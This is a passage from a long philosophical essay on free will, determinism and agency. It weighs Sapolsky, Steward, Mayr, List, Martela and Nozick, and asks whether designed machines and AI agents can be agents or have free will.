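Sapolsky replies to his critics that people are machines like sea slugs and chimpanzees, not like microwaves. Such machines cope with endless new situations by sorting them into categories. Someone who knows not to shove frail old people, except out of the way of a runaway car, can apply the rule to people and cars she has never seen. Sapolsky then asks how she acquired her categories. He imagines a police officer whose unconscious bias against leprechauns makes the officer focus on them when looking for a criminal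 in a crowd, though the officer never chose to categorize people that way.

Sapolsky has the stronger argument in this exchange, because the fact that nobody can list all the answers in advance doesn't mean that more than one is possible. Nobody has written down the result of every long division, yet the two numbers and the method determine each result. Ines's judgement could be new, difficult and her own, and still be the only one she could have reached from where she started.

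So Mitchell's account depends on noise, but noise in the parts of a system may never affect the whole. The atoms in a brass cogwheel jiggle at random while the clock keeps good time. Sapolsky says that the nervous system regulates its own randomness, as a drama teacher sets the terms of a student's improvisation. That is a reason to expect chance to play only a limited role in the brain. But improvising students do say things that their teacher's instructions left open, and Sapolsky has not shown that noise never changes a decision.

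Mitchell also accuses Sapolsky of circular reasoning for saying that we lack free will now because we never had it before. Sapolsky's argument is better read as Strawson's regress run forwards from birth. A newborn has no control over what she is like, and each of her later states comes entirely from an earlier one and from surroundings she did not choose.

This argument depends on the word "entirely", which Mitchell disputes. It also depends on the assumption that control cannot develop out of things that lack it, which is doubtful whatever physicists discover. A newborn cannot speak French, and each of her later states grows out of an earlier one, yet millions of people learn to speak it. Mitchell points out that adults first teach children self-control, and that as the children grow up they can take charge of it themselves, practising it as a skill and considering what motives they ought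 to have. Sapolsky can ask, as Strawson would, why some people practise and others don't, but that question is about who deserves credit for self-control, not whether anyone has it.

### Decisions on a knife edge

Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, thinks Sapolsky has refuted a kind of freedom that nobody should want. He defines "Sapolsky-freedom" as making at least some decisions in which no event in the history of the universe influenced which option one chose. People obviously don't have this. But someone who says "My mother taught me things that influenced my decision, but I chose freely" is not contradicting herself, so "free will" does not mean Sapolsky-freedom. Balaguer also would not want to make decisions that his own preferences, or what he learned from his parents and friends, could not affect.

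Sapolsky objects that he meant only the events that made you who you are at that moment, so a closed ice cream shop doesn't take away your freedom. This helps his argument only a little, because what Ines learned from her mother is one of the events that made her who she is, and she would choose worse if it had no influence on her.

Balaguer also describes a kind of freedom that would require determinism to be false, and argues that Sapolsky's evidence does not bear on it. He locates it in what he calls torn decisions, in which someone feels that two or more options are tied for best and chooses while still feeling so. Suppose the clinic wants an answer by five o'clock, and at one minute to five Ines still has no idea whether it would be better to go or to stay. Balaguer hypothesizes that, in at least some such cases, the whole past and all the laws of nature give each option a probability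 of about one half, and nothing else influences which one she takes. Everything on Sapolsky's list could have guaranteed that she would be torn between exactly those options at that minute, and still left open which she chose. When one option is clearly best, Balaguer has no objection to the choice being determined.

Someone may object that, in that case, a random quantum event in Ines's brain made the choice and she did not. Balaguer answers that the chance events would be parts of her decision, not earlier causes of it, because by hypothesis nothing had tipped the balance before she decided. When a baseball breaks a window, we can say that the ball broke it or that the ball's particles did, and the two descriptions are compatible. In the same way, he says, the event that settled what happened next was Ines's thinking "I'll go."

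Balaguer does not claim that anyone makes such decisions. He thinks there is no good reason to believe or reject the idea. Sapolsky thinks it can never happen in a living thing, because hidden biological factors will always break the tie. He points out that people blamed schizophrenia on bad mothers and dyslexia on laziness until scientists found causes that nobody had suspected. This is good evidence that many apparent ties have hidden tie-breakers, as Balaguer already grants, but it does not show that all do.

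### Learning where the buttons are

In *Agency in a Deterministic World*, Andrada (2025) grants Sapolsky everything he says about free will and asks how much agency is left. She starts from his account of how politicians and billionaires condition voters by repeatedly linking certain words with certain groups of people. If people can change how others respond by changing those others' surroundings, they can change their own responses in the same way. Odysseus knew that he would not resist the Sirens' song, so he had himself tied to the mast. Patients in therapy learn to respond differently to what upsets them, and people with Alzheimer's disease can manage better when someone adapts their homes. Andrada concludes that a deterministic world has at least as much room for agency as it has for marketing.

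Sapolsky agrees, and says that none of this requires free will. He describes an experiment, published by George Ainslie in 1974, in which pigeons could peck a lever at once for a small amount of food or wait and get more. 95% of them pecked. Ainslie then added a second lever that disabled the first, so pecking it forced a pigeon to wait for the larger reward, and about 30% used it. Recovering alcoholics also differ in how well they know themselves. One can sit in a bar with friends and drink soda water, another knows that she must stay out of the bar, and a third avoids the whole street. Sapolsky thinks we need to explain how circumstances that nobody controlled produced a brain that can do this.

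Sapolsky and Andrada agree that people can do more than step (3) allows. The woman who avoids the street has received a craving, but she has arranged her life so that it does not control where she walks. Sapolsky says that we are the only machines that know we are machines and can learn which buttons control us. Having conceded this, he can still defend the part of step (5) about freedom, but hardly the part about agency, unless being an agent takes more than Andrada supposes.

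### Settling what was open

Steward, who teaches at the University of Leeds, thinks it does take more. She sets out her idea of agency in *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. When iron rusts, we can say that oxygen and water act on the iron or that the iron acts on them. It hardly matters which, because rust will form once they are together. Such things have what the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus called one-way powers, which they must exercise when the conditions are right. A two-way power is a power to do something or not to do it in the very same conditions. Ines, for example, can raise her arm in the next second or leave it where it is. According to Steward, only something with two-way powers can really act.

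Her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) uses this idea to argue that determinism is false. Antony Eagle quotes the argument in *AJP Book Note*. It runs roughly as follows.

- If determinism is true, the future is not open.
- If there are animals that move themselves, the future is open.
- There are animals that move themselves.
- So determinism is false.

The second premise depends on what Steward calls settling. When an animal acts, it settles some question, such as whether its leg will move now, and it cannot settle a question that something else has already settled. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled every question. Animals would then have nothing left to settle, so there would be no actions and no agents.

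Steward therefore agrees with the cogwheel objector that if earlier events fully caused everything Ines does, she would be no more an agent than a cogwheel is. The objector adds that earlier events do fully cause it, and concludes that there are no agents. Steward is sure that there are agents, and so concludes that earlier events do not fully cause everything Ines does. She rejects step (1) as well as step (2). Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, holds that a person's desires and decisions, however strong or firm, never make an action inevitable, because the person still has to act.

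The openness Steward has in mind is often modest. A bored cat that spots a mouse in the grass may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but the cat still settles which way to creep, how fast, and when to pause. Steward also describes a jumping spider, *Portia*, which failed to lure another spider out of the middle of its web. *Portia* vanished for about an hour, reappeared on a rock high above the web, let herself down on a thread and swung in to eat her prey. Steward says the spider hunted by instinct but settled how to do it. Most philosophers who reject determinism for the sake of free will give the power of settling only to human beings. This looks like special pleading, which Steward's view avoids.

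She thinks this idea of agency is deeply rooted in us, and cites evidence that infants as young as three months treat living creatures and inanimate things differently. This supports the view that we sort the world this way from very early on, but it doesn't show that the sorting has anything to do with determinism. A baby may expect a cat to move by itself without having any view about whether past events determine the cat's movements.

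Elizabeth Anscombe had suggested something similar in 1971. She argued that a cause need not make its effect necessary. For example, a nurse may catch flu from a patient although others who met him stayed well. She thought that human freedom requires undetermined physical events, but that being undetermined is not enough to make an event free. She suggested tentatively that the intentional behaviour of animals might require undetermined events too.

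### Could an agent's actions be settled in advance?

Mayr (2022), in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*, examines and rejects three defenses of these suggestions. The first comes from Anscombe, who argued in 1983 that if laws determined the movements of all the particles in our bodies, the particles would do all the causing, and saying that thoughts and actions cause things would only be a convenient way of speaking.

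Mayr answers that determinism is the claim that the past fixes what happens, which leaves open how the past does this. He uses an idea of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which several small-scale states fuse into one larger state and no longer exist separately within it. The earlier states could guarantee the fusion, and the larger state could then cause what follows. Everything would be determined, but the larger state would still have effects of its own. Nobody knows whether thoughts are like this, but the example shows that Anscombe's conclusion does not follow from determinism alone. The comparison between desires and boiling water supports the same point with a more familiar case.

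The second defence is that an agent must be the true source of what it does, and cannot be if earlier events made its action necessary. Mayr imagines bank robbers whose threats are so terrible that a clerk cannot help opening the safe. The threats make it inevitable that the safe will open only by making it inevitable that the clerk opens it, and without him it would stay shut. His role would be redundant only if the robbers already knew the code and had started the lock themselves. The clerk is not free, and we should not blame him, but he still turns the dial himself. Mayr also mentions Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand, I can do no other." If Luther's character made that literally true, it was still Luther who took the stand.

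Mayr's example of a magnet is especially useful against step (3). John Locke thought that a moving billiard ball that strikes another only passes on the motion it received and doesn't really produce any. The last cogwheel does the same. Mayr points out that this seems true of the ball because what goes in and what comes out are the same sort of thing. But when a strong electric current makes an object magnetic, the object starts attracting metal. Nobody would say that the magnet merely passes on the current, even if each stage makes the next inevitable. Ines received a rent increase, a temperament and a letter, and she decided to move to another city, so if a magnet does more than pass on what it received, she certainly does too.

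The third defence relies on the idea that deliberation would be pointless if the outcome were inevitable. Mayr in effect replies by distinguishing determinism from fate. He also sees no special difficulty in animals' ability to adapt to changing circumstances. But human beings, unlike cats, can ask whether their aims are good and adopt new ones as a result, and he leaves open whether that ability could exist in a deterministic world.

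None of this deals directly with settling, the centre of Steward's case. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, argues that "settle" has more than one sense. He imagines reading about the Kennedy assassination and making up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles what he believes. In a deterministic world, the distant past had also settled what he would come to believe. Both can be true, because his mind was still not made up until that moment. Steward's argument requires that the ordinary idea of agency include settling in the sense that nothing earlier guaranteed the result, and Clarke finds nothing in her book that shows this.

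Mayr suggests a related reading, on which much of what we do, such as shifting in a chair, happens without our deciding to start it but counts as our doing because we can step in and change it. Someone who steps in makes a difference to what would otherwise have happened, and she can do so even if causes guaranteed that she would step in.

Steward (2013), in *Responses*, concedes that her criticism of compatibilism mostly concerns one version, on which an action is just a movement caused by mental states. Like Velleman, she thinks this version leaves out the agent. But someone can agree with her on this point and still accept determinism, for instance by holding that whole animals cause their movements and that earlier events guarantee that they will.

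### Can a bird refute determinism?

Many people will distrust Steward's argument for a simpler reason. Whether determinism is true seems to be a question for physicists, and it would be surprising if someone could answer it by observing animals such as starlings.

Steward accepts that physicists might someday show that determinism is true, but she denies that only physicists could settle the question. Determinism covers every fact about the future, including who will be prime minister, whether a stock market will crash and how much sun lotion will be left in the bottle on her desk. Physicists do not study such things, so the claim that the laws of physics fix them all is metaphysical, and philosophers are entitled to dispute it. She thinks it preposterous that physical laws determined every stock market crash rather than merely allowed it.

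Steward is right that this question is not for physicists alone to settle. But a determinist can accept that crashes and speeches have effects of their own. If Mayr is right that determinism does not specify how the past brings about later events, the past could have guaranteed a bank's collapse through a crash, and the crash would have been as real a cause as any other.

The difficulty for Steward is whether we can conclude from a starling's agency that determinism is false. Eagle compares agency to adaptation. People once thought that being well adapted included having been designed that way. After biologists discovered that evolution needs no designer, people went on calling animals well adapted, and they had been right to do so all along. Anyone who had argued "Animals are well adapted, so there is a designer" would have drawn a false conclusion from a true premise. Eagle thinks that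 if physicists discovered deterministic laws for everything in animals' bodies, we would likewise go on calling animals agents.

Steward's view of that possibility supports him. If physicists proved determinism beyond doubt, she says, she would withdraw the claim that agency requires indeterminism rather than conclude that there had never been any agents. This is sensible, but it means she is surer that starlings act than that acting requires an open future. The bird's wings are good evidence that it acts, but they are no evidence that acting requires an open future, since they would look the same in a deterministic world. Her argument therefore has to rest on her analysis of the concept of agency, and if Clarke is right, that concept does not commit us to an open future. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also concludes that Steward needs a stronger case.

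### What would chance add?

Suppose that step (2) is false because some of what happens in our brains is a matter of chance. This may not make our decisions any more up to us, a problem philosophers call the luck objection. In Alfred Mele's well-known version, a man named Joe decides at noon to do something. If his decision was undetermined, there is another possible world, with the same laws and exactly the same past, in which he decides at noon not to do it. Since nothing before noon differs between the two worlds, the difference in what Joe decides seems to be luck. If so, it is hard to see how the decision was up to him.

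Steward (2009), in *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, describes Joe, who is deciding whether to move in with his girlfriend. He loves her, hates his bedsit and gets depressed when he is alone. Her flat is nicer and nearer his work, sharing would save money, and he can think of no reason against it. Deciding against it at that moment, with all this in mind, would be like a fit of madness. Steward agrees with compatibilists that the power to do so is not worth having.

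Some libertarians reply that a cause can explain a result without guaranteeing it. Bubonic plague kills 50% to 90% of people who go untreated, and the antibiotic tetracycline cuts the risk to 5% to 10%. If Alice takes the drug and survives, we can say that she survived because of it. So Joe's excellent reasons might explain his decision even if there was a small chance that he would decide the other way. Steward accepts this point about explanation but doesn't find it reassuring, because Alice was still partly lucky and Joe has no reason to want even a small chance that his decision will go against everything he cares about.

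Other libertarians confine free will to close decisions. Peter van Inwagen concluded that we have "precious little free will", and Laura Ekstrom suggested that people are most free when their reasons give a preference a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8. Steward finds it bizarre that seeing clearly what to do should make anyone less free.

That complaint does not apply to Balaguer's account of torn decisions, because he counts ordinary clear-headed choices as free in Hume's sense and requires chance only where the options are tied. When Ines is torn, a chance result does her no harm. He thinks it also does her some good, because otherwise something outside her conscious reasons, such as a forgotten advertisement, would break the tie. But a chance event in her neurons is not one of her reasons either. If it counts as part of her decision, so could an unconscious bias that works in the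 same neurons. Chance would spare her the influence of the advertisement, which may be worth something, but it would not give her a new way of choosing.

Steward's own answer is that Joe needs only the power not to decide just then, not the power to decide against moving in. He could have left it a little longer, and nobody needs a special reason for that. This removes the madness, and it may be enough for her account of what acting is. But it would do little to reassure someone who fears being a cogwheel, because the past could still guarantee that Ines will accept the job before the weekend, even if it left open whether she signs at 4:02 or 4:03.

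*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, argues that this dispute starts in the wrong place. If nature is full of chance, open possibilities need no further explanation, but control does. On this view, control comes from an organism's large-scale structure, which constrains what its parts do, so that the organism directs its own behaviour without having to manage every molecule.

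This is a better proposal than looking for freedom in chance events, but it makes chance look unnecessary. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply to a companion paper by Mitchell and Henry Potter, points out that on their view control appears only where something constrains randomness. If so, an organism with the same structure in a world without randomness should have at least as much control.

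Mitchell would answer that if the particles' behaviour were fully determined, the particles would already have fixed everything, and the structure would make no difference. But this is Anscombe's argument about the particles, and Mayr's reply applies here too. The past could fix what Ines does through her memories, her judgement and her promise to work on Saturday, and these would still be what stopped her from going to the concert.

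## A programmed system: does having been designed rule out agency?

A programmed machine has makers who wanted something from it, whereas nobody built Ines to accept the job at the clinic. The machine behaves as it does because of how its makers built it. The cogwheel comparison should be strongest here, because the system really is a machine. If such a machine could be an agent, then being made by outside causes would not be enough to rule out agency in Ines. If none could, we would need to know why, and whether the reason also applies to people.

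### The perfect android

In *The Importance of Free Will*, Wolf (1981) imagined an android that looks and behaves just like a human being. Its programmer decides its choices and even its thoughts, and stays connected to it to program its responses day to day or moment to moment. Wolf compared the programmer and the android to an author and a character, or to a magician and a person whose thoughts and movements the magician completely controls.

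Wolf asked how we should feel about such a thing. We resent people who hurt us and are grateful to people who help us. A car that won't start may annoy a mechanic, but it would be absurd for him to punish it. Wolf thought only the mechanic's attitude would fit the facts about the android. It might choose what to do, but only because its programmer made it choose that, so it was "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of someone else. This is step (3), with a programmer in place of earlier events.

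Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* replies that Wolf's programmer is really an operator. To make the android pass for human, she would need to know at every moment what it sees and hears, like someone steering a remotely operated vehicle along the ocean floor. We can then reasonably resent what the android does, because we are resenting the operator. If it murdered someone, we would lock her up, not the android. But if she wrote its instructions, stored them in it and never interfered again, and nobody could tell it from a human being, we would have the same grounds for treating it as responsible as we have for treating one another as responsible.

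The first part of this reply is right, because Wolf's android is in the position of the earliest Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists controlled from moment to moment, and we can learn little from it about a system that runs without its makers. The second part is too quick, because people who think responsibility depends partly on an agent's history, as Fischer and Ravizza do, will want to know how the android came to behave like a person before they blame it.

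### Ted's robot

The same source raises a harder problem for machines that run by themselves. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs up strings and pulleys so that a gun fires whenever anyone opens his door. If the gun kills the postman, the contraption has only carried out what Ted wanted. Ted later builds an armed robot that patrols his yard, compares faces with a database of friends, and adds anyone Ted speaks to calmly at the door. The usual postman is in the database, but one day he is ill and the robot kills his substitute. Sending the robot to a psychiatric hospital would be as pointless as sending the strings.

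The argument drawn from these cases is that an agent must have original agency, and anything designed and programmed has only agency derived from its designer. Every machine is designed and programmed, so no machine can be an agent. On this view, even a machine that learns its own rules through reward and punishment derives its agency from whoever hands out the rewards.

But Ted's case mainly shows whom to blame. If he had trained a dog to attack strangers, we would blame him and not the dog, though the dog would still have chased and bitten the postman. The claim that designed things have only derived agency is also wrong about Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed from the first cell. He deliberates and decides as other people do, and even those who think he isn't responsible seldom deny that he acts. And if agency belongs to whoever gives the rewards, some of Ines's agency belongs to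 the teachers who praised her patience.

*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) defends the possibility of machine agency against Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that computers cannot act. Baker held that forming an intention requires thinking of oneself as "I", and that no set of programmed rules could produce this ability. Berkich replies that the requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds.

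He also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too simple. He describes a wind-up toy car that follows a route notched into a plastic disk. Whoever cuts the notches decides everything the car does, apart from what obstacles do to it. But programmers can build machines that sense their surroundings, learn by trial and error, or write further programs. Such a machine is like a car that cuts new notches in its disk whenever it meets a wall. Alan Turing proposed something similar in 1950, which was to write a program like a child's mind and then educate it.

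Berkich gives the real example of two Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the obstacles and slopes themselves and worked out a route. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", but the rovers did more than pass on what their makers gave them. The engineers could not have put the route into them, because they did not know where all the rocks were.

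### Three conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should judge an artificial system by the conditions we apply to people, and proposes three:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

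He holds that something has free will if and only if it meets all three conditions. He doesn't require control over one's whole past or the power to break laws of nature, since no judge asks whether a defendant had either before holding him to a contract.

Suppose the hospital Ines left uses an AI system to keep its wards staffed. When a nurse falls ill, the system checks the rota and hires a replacement from an agency. According to List, beliefs represent how things are, and desires represent how things should be. If we can explain what the system did only by saying that it represented Saturday's shift as empty and aimed to fill it, we have good reason to think it meets the first condition.

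In List's view, the second condition follows from how such explanations work. Anyone who gives one assumes that the agent has several options, evaluates them in light of its goals and takes one. Economists assume this about shoppers. If the ward manager asks why the system hired an agency worker when it could have offered a colleague overtime, she too assumes that it had both options.

For the third condition, List asks what would have happened if things had been different. In his example, he raises his arm to vote "yes". If he had not intended to vote "yes", he would not have raised it, and if he had intended to in other similar circumstances, he would have. The exact state of his brain is too detailed to pass this test. If a few of Ines's neurons had fired slightly differently but she had still intended to sign, she would have signed anyway. The hospital's system meets the condition if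 its choices change when its goal changes from the cheapest cover to the fairest, and stay the same under small changes to the electrical states of its chips.

If a cause is whatever makes the difference to the result, this also answers the worry that nerve cells leave nothing for Ines's reasons to cause. Someone who thinks that causes produce their effects, as one billiard ball pushes another, will say that the cells still do all the causing.

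All three conditions apply to the system as an agent, not to the hardware it runs on. A software engineer couldn't manage with only a description of electricity flowing through microchips, and describing a voter as a mass of cells won't tell us why she votes as she does. For the same reason, List attributes free will to the whole system and not to the computer, just as Ines, not her brain, signs the contract. Dennett's test for beliefs and goals is whether attributing them predicts behaviour well. List treats a successful explanation of this kind as evidence that the agency is real, but he doesn't think agency consists in being explainable this way.

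List's test excludes thermostats and simple chess programs. We could describe a chess program as considering its moves and choosing the best, or we could describe it with a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board. The rule explains the program's behaviour equally well without referring to choice, so List thinks calling the program free would be an over-interpretation. He concedes in a footnote that the rule may be hard to state without mentioning the program's goal.

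List says that the case for free will becomes strong when a system is so complex that we cannot practically explain it without treating it as an agent. But what is impractical for us might be easy for better scientists, and Ines would not lose her free will if they published a complete account of her cells. List can answer that the complexity is only evidence of agency, and that the account would still not show which differences mattered to her decision.

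### Can a deterministic algorithm leave anything open?

A system running a deterministic algorithm can do only one thing next, given the exact state of its circuits. Almost 60% of the philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, but List cannot simply side with them, because he says that free will requires alternatives and some compatibilists disagree.

He answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose the circuits of the hospital's system could be in either of two states this evening.

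| Exact state of the circuits | What the system is doing, described by its goals | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparing overtime with an agency nurse | Offers overtime |
| 2 | Comparing overtime with an agency nurse | Hires an agency nurse |

The circuits are not random, so if they are in state 1, the system will offer overtime. But the description in the middle column fits both states, so relative to that description either outcome is possible. List concludes that the best account of a system as an agent may leave several futures open even if its parts are deterministic. He argues that the alternatives at the level of agency are the ones that matter for free will, and that the same holds for people with deterministic brains.

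A spun coin also meets this part of List's account. The description "someone spun it hard" leaves both heads and tails open, although the coin's exact motion settles which it will be. List would say that the coin fails the first condition because it has no goals. But an incompatibilist will object that the hospital's system was in fact in state 1, and that hiring an agency nurse looks possible only because the description leaves that out. The consequence argument starts from a complete description of the past, so List's distinction does not refute it. He has given another reading of "could have done otherwise", which economists and managers use all the time, but the incompatibilist can still say that it is not the one that matters for blame.

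The distinction also doesn't help much with easy choices. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant. He insists that he still has a choice, and he surely does. But a description of him as an agent would include his dislike, and given that, it is hard to see how more than one outcome remains open. It is a choice, it seems, because wine was on the menu and he would have ordered it if he had preferred it. This is close to Hume's hypothetical liberty, and it doesn't require several levels.

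### Do present systems already qualify?

List's aim is to set out the criteria for free will, so he does not claim that any existing system has it. Martela (2025) goes further in *Artificial intelligence and free will*. He considers agents that combine a large language model, which generates text from patterns learned from a great deal of writing, with parts that store memories, make plans and carry them out. He argues that such agents set goals for themselves, break them into plans and adjust the plans when they get feedback.

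According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both seem to meet all three conditions for free will, because we must assume they have it to understand and predict them. The drone adds little evidence, since its inventor decides what it can do, so Martela's claim about real systems depends mostly on agents like Voyager.

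Martela calls what these agents have "functional free will" and contrasts it with physical free will. List rejects the contrast because it might suggest that the functional kind is inferior. He thinks there is only one kind of free will and that it belongs to agents, so it makes no sense to look for a superior version in their physics.

They also differ in emphasis about responsibility. Martela thinks that responsibility may move from developers to the systems themselves, though he agrees that free will alone is not enough for it. List says that a responsible agent must also be able to think morally, and that great apes probably have free will without this ability. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, resists treating AI systems as ethical agents. She distinguishes the ability to act on information from the ability to decide in accordance with one's own desires, two views of what agency is,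 and argues that AI lacks the second. She would rather we treated a system's behaviour as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decided what to build. Her concern is reasonable where someone like Ted might use his robot to avoid blame. But we can hold the makers responsible without settling whether what they made is an agent, just as we hold the owner of a dangerous dog responsible without settling whether the dog is one.

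### Objectives set in advance

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are agents even in a basic sense. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems work within the "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", so their goals are more apparent than real. They add that language models respond mechanically to prompts, cannot learn from experience as it happens, and cannot modify their own behaviour.

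Some of this was already doubtful in 2025 as a description of the agents that Martela discusses, which store memories and refine their tactics in response to what happens. Even if the language model inside such an agent stays the same, what the agent has stored can change what it does next, so it is hard to call its behaviour rigid.

"Pre-programmed" is also a misleading word for the goals of such systems. A programmer can write "keep the room at 20 degrees" into a thermostat, but a language model gets most of its tendencies from training, and these may not be the ones its developers intended. Berkich makes a similar point about programs that evolve through mutation and selection. People can develop such a program without knowing how it does its task, so he says that, strictly speaking, it has no programmer.

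Formosa and colleagues could accept all this and keep their main point. A system's goals come from outside it, whether from code or from training. An agent that makes and revises its own plans may still be pursuing an aim that its training or a user gave it.

This reply applies to people too. Natural selection gave Ines her liking for sugar and much of her attachment to her sister. Her parents taught her to keep promises before she was old enough to have an opinion about it. The bacterium swims towards food because its ancestors survived by doing so. If having objectives set in advance by something else rules out agency, there are no agents, including the example that Formosa and colleagues use to explain agency.

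People set a machine's objectives on purpose, whereas evolution has no purposes, but this difference doesn't seem to rule out agency. Parents have purposes for their children, and shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, yet we don't usually consider a sheepdog less of an agent than a wolf. Professor Plum, who was programmed at birth to reason selfishly, still plans and decides, whatever we conclude about his guilt.

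A better difference between living things and most machines is that a living thing, such as a bacterium, works to keep itself alive. If it fails, it no longer exists, so its goal is its own in a way that filling the rota is not the hospital system's. Yet people also act for goals that have nothing to do with their survival, or that threaten it, as when Ines nurses patients with a dangerous infection. Formosa and colleagues might say that only a creature that first had to look after itself could come to care about such things. Agency may have arisen that way in animals, but showing that it cannot arise in any other way would take a further argument.

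They also count the ability to examine and change one's values as part of full autonomy, along with self-respect and a decent range of options. Their example of someone without such a range, borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink his drop of water now or later. They think current systems cannot revise their values, and they compare these systems to people shaped by severely oppressive upbringings, because training imposes values that the systems cannot question.

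That comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. A woman raised to believe that wives must always obey their husbands may be less autonomous than Ines, but she still runs a household, keeps secrets and decides what to tell her children. We pity her because she is an agent and her upbringing has limited what she can do. If AI systems are like her, they are agents with little autonomy. The man in the pit is also an agent, although he has almost nothing to decide.

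Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system might weigh ethical principles across many new situations and so have a limited kind of moral agency, though they doubt that anyone would therefore owe it anything. If a system could also question the values its training gave it, and give some of them up for good reasons, the fact that its makers chose its first values would count against its agency no more than Ines's parents' lessons count against hers.

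## Nozick and the value of a caused life

The cogwheel objector could accept that people, animals and perhaps some machines are agents, and still say that their agency is worthless. According to step (6), agency has value only if it includes a freedom that cogwheels lack, by which the objector means the freedom of an ultimate source. Robert Nozick took the worry behind this step seriously in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He complained that philosophers usually treat free will as a problem about punishment and responsibility. He had no particular wish to punish other people or to have them hold him responsible, but he feared that without free will we are "merely the playthings of external forces", with less dignity and value than we thought.

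Nozick did not think chance would help. If our actions were as random as the moment when a uranium atom gives off an alpha particle, we would again be only places where things happen. He wanted an account of action that leaves agents valuable, and he admitted that none of his attempts fully satisfied him. *Metaphysics III* (2001), a chapter on this part of his work, says critics have tended to play it down because it is inconclusive. But his work is useful for testing step (6), because he tried to identify exactly which kind of value determinism threatens.

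### Four kinds of value

Selim Berker sets out Nozick's four kinds of value in *Phil. 169* (2019), his notes for a course on the book. Suppose Ines sees a boy fall into a canal, jumps into the cold water and pulls him out.

| Kind of value | Definition | In the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The value a thing has in itself, whatever follows from it | Ines's concern for the boy is good even if she fails to reach him |
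| Instrumental | The value a thing has because of its actual or expected results | The jump is good because it saves the boy |
| Originative | The value a thing has because of the value it newly introduces into the world | The jump is good because it adds something good and does not merely pass it on |
| Contributory | The value a thing has because there is more value with it than without it, even if other things change to make up for its absence | Without the jump a cyclist might have called for help, but the boy would have drowned first |

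Nozick held that if determinism is true, our actions have no originative value. On that assumption, the state of the world in 1850, together with the laws of nature, already guaranteed that the boy would survive. Ines's jump was one step in the process that saved him, so she seems like a postman who makes someone richer by delivering a cheque from someone else.

The jump can still have contributory value. Without it, the boy dies even if everything else adjusts as favourably as possible. The actual world is better because Ines jumped, whether or not earlier events guaranteed that she would.

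Berker grants that a determined action may bring no new instrumental value into the world, but he does not see why determinism should stop it from bringing new originative value. His doubt is reasonable, because conditions that guarantee a good thing don't already contain it, just as a newly sown wheat field doesn't contain bread. The late bus that put Ines beside the canal also led to the boy's survival, so it shares the jump's value as a means. But in 1850 there was no boy to save, and nobody had yet been brave on his behalf. So the rescue newly introduces value, in the ordinary sense of "newly", even if determinism is true.

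A defender of Nozick could reply that something is new in the relevant sense only if nothing earlier guaranteed it. Determinism then rules out originative value by definition, and we need a reason to care about this sort of newness. If a deterministic world had no first moment, nothing in it would ever have introduced any value, yet it could be full of happy people. A chance event, however, would have originative value in this sense even if nobody did it. If a rotten branch broke off at random and fell within the boy's reach, its fall would have originative value, but that would give it no dignity. Nozick's remarks about uranium suggest that he would agree. He was looking for something that comes from the agent, and being undetermined does not make an event come from an agent.

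### Giving reasons their weight

Nozick did try to describe undetermined choices that would come from the agent. When Ines was deciding about the job, she had reasons to go and reasons to stay. On Nozick's proposal, these reasons had no exact weights until she gave them weights by deciding. Psychologists might explain why living near her sister counted as a reason for her at all, but not why it outweighed her friendships on the ward. Either missing her sister would cause her to go or her friendships would cause her to stay, but nothing determined beforehand which would happen.

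The weights then carry over to later decisions, as a court's ruling sets a precedent that later courts can overturn for good reason. Nozick used this against the claim that people always act on their strongest motive. Asking Ines to make a similar choice might not reveal which of her motives was already stronger, because the new choice might itself settle which one is stronger.

This resembles Balaguer's torn decisions and faces the same difficulty, because giving weights to reasons may be no less arbitrary than tossing a coin. Nozick suggested that a decision could avoid being arbitrary by justifying itself. Ines might decide to put family first, and that principle would support both moving and adopting the principle itself. But a decision to put her patients and friends first could justify itself equally well, so self-justification does not explain why she should make one decision rather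 than the other. According to Berker, Nozick gave up the proposal because of such doubts.

Berker also asks what causes the action. A fact such as "my sister lives there" does not obviously cause anything by itself, so the cause may be that Ines accepts it as a reason. If nothing caused her to accept it, her acceptance is an uncaused event as mysterious as Chisholm's prime mover. If something did, we can ask why she gave weight to that, and so on.

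### Doing right by no accident

Nozick's other approach accepts determinism, though he called the result "second best". It borrows from his theory of knowledge, on which someone who knows something would not believe it if it were false. He proposed that actions can track what is right much as beliefs can track what is true. In Berker's statement of the theory, a person's right action tracks its rightness if two further conditions hold.

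- If the action were not permitted, she would not do it.
- If the action were mandatory, she would do it.

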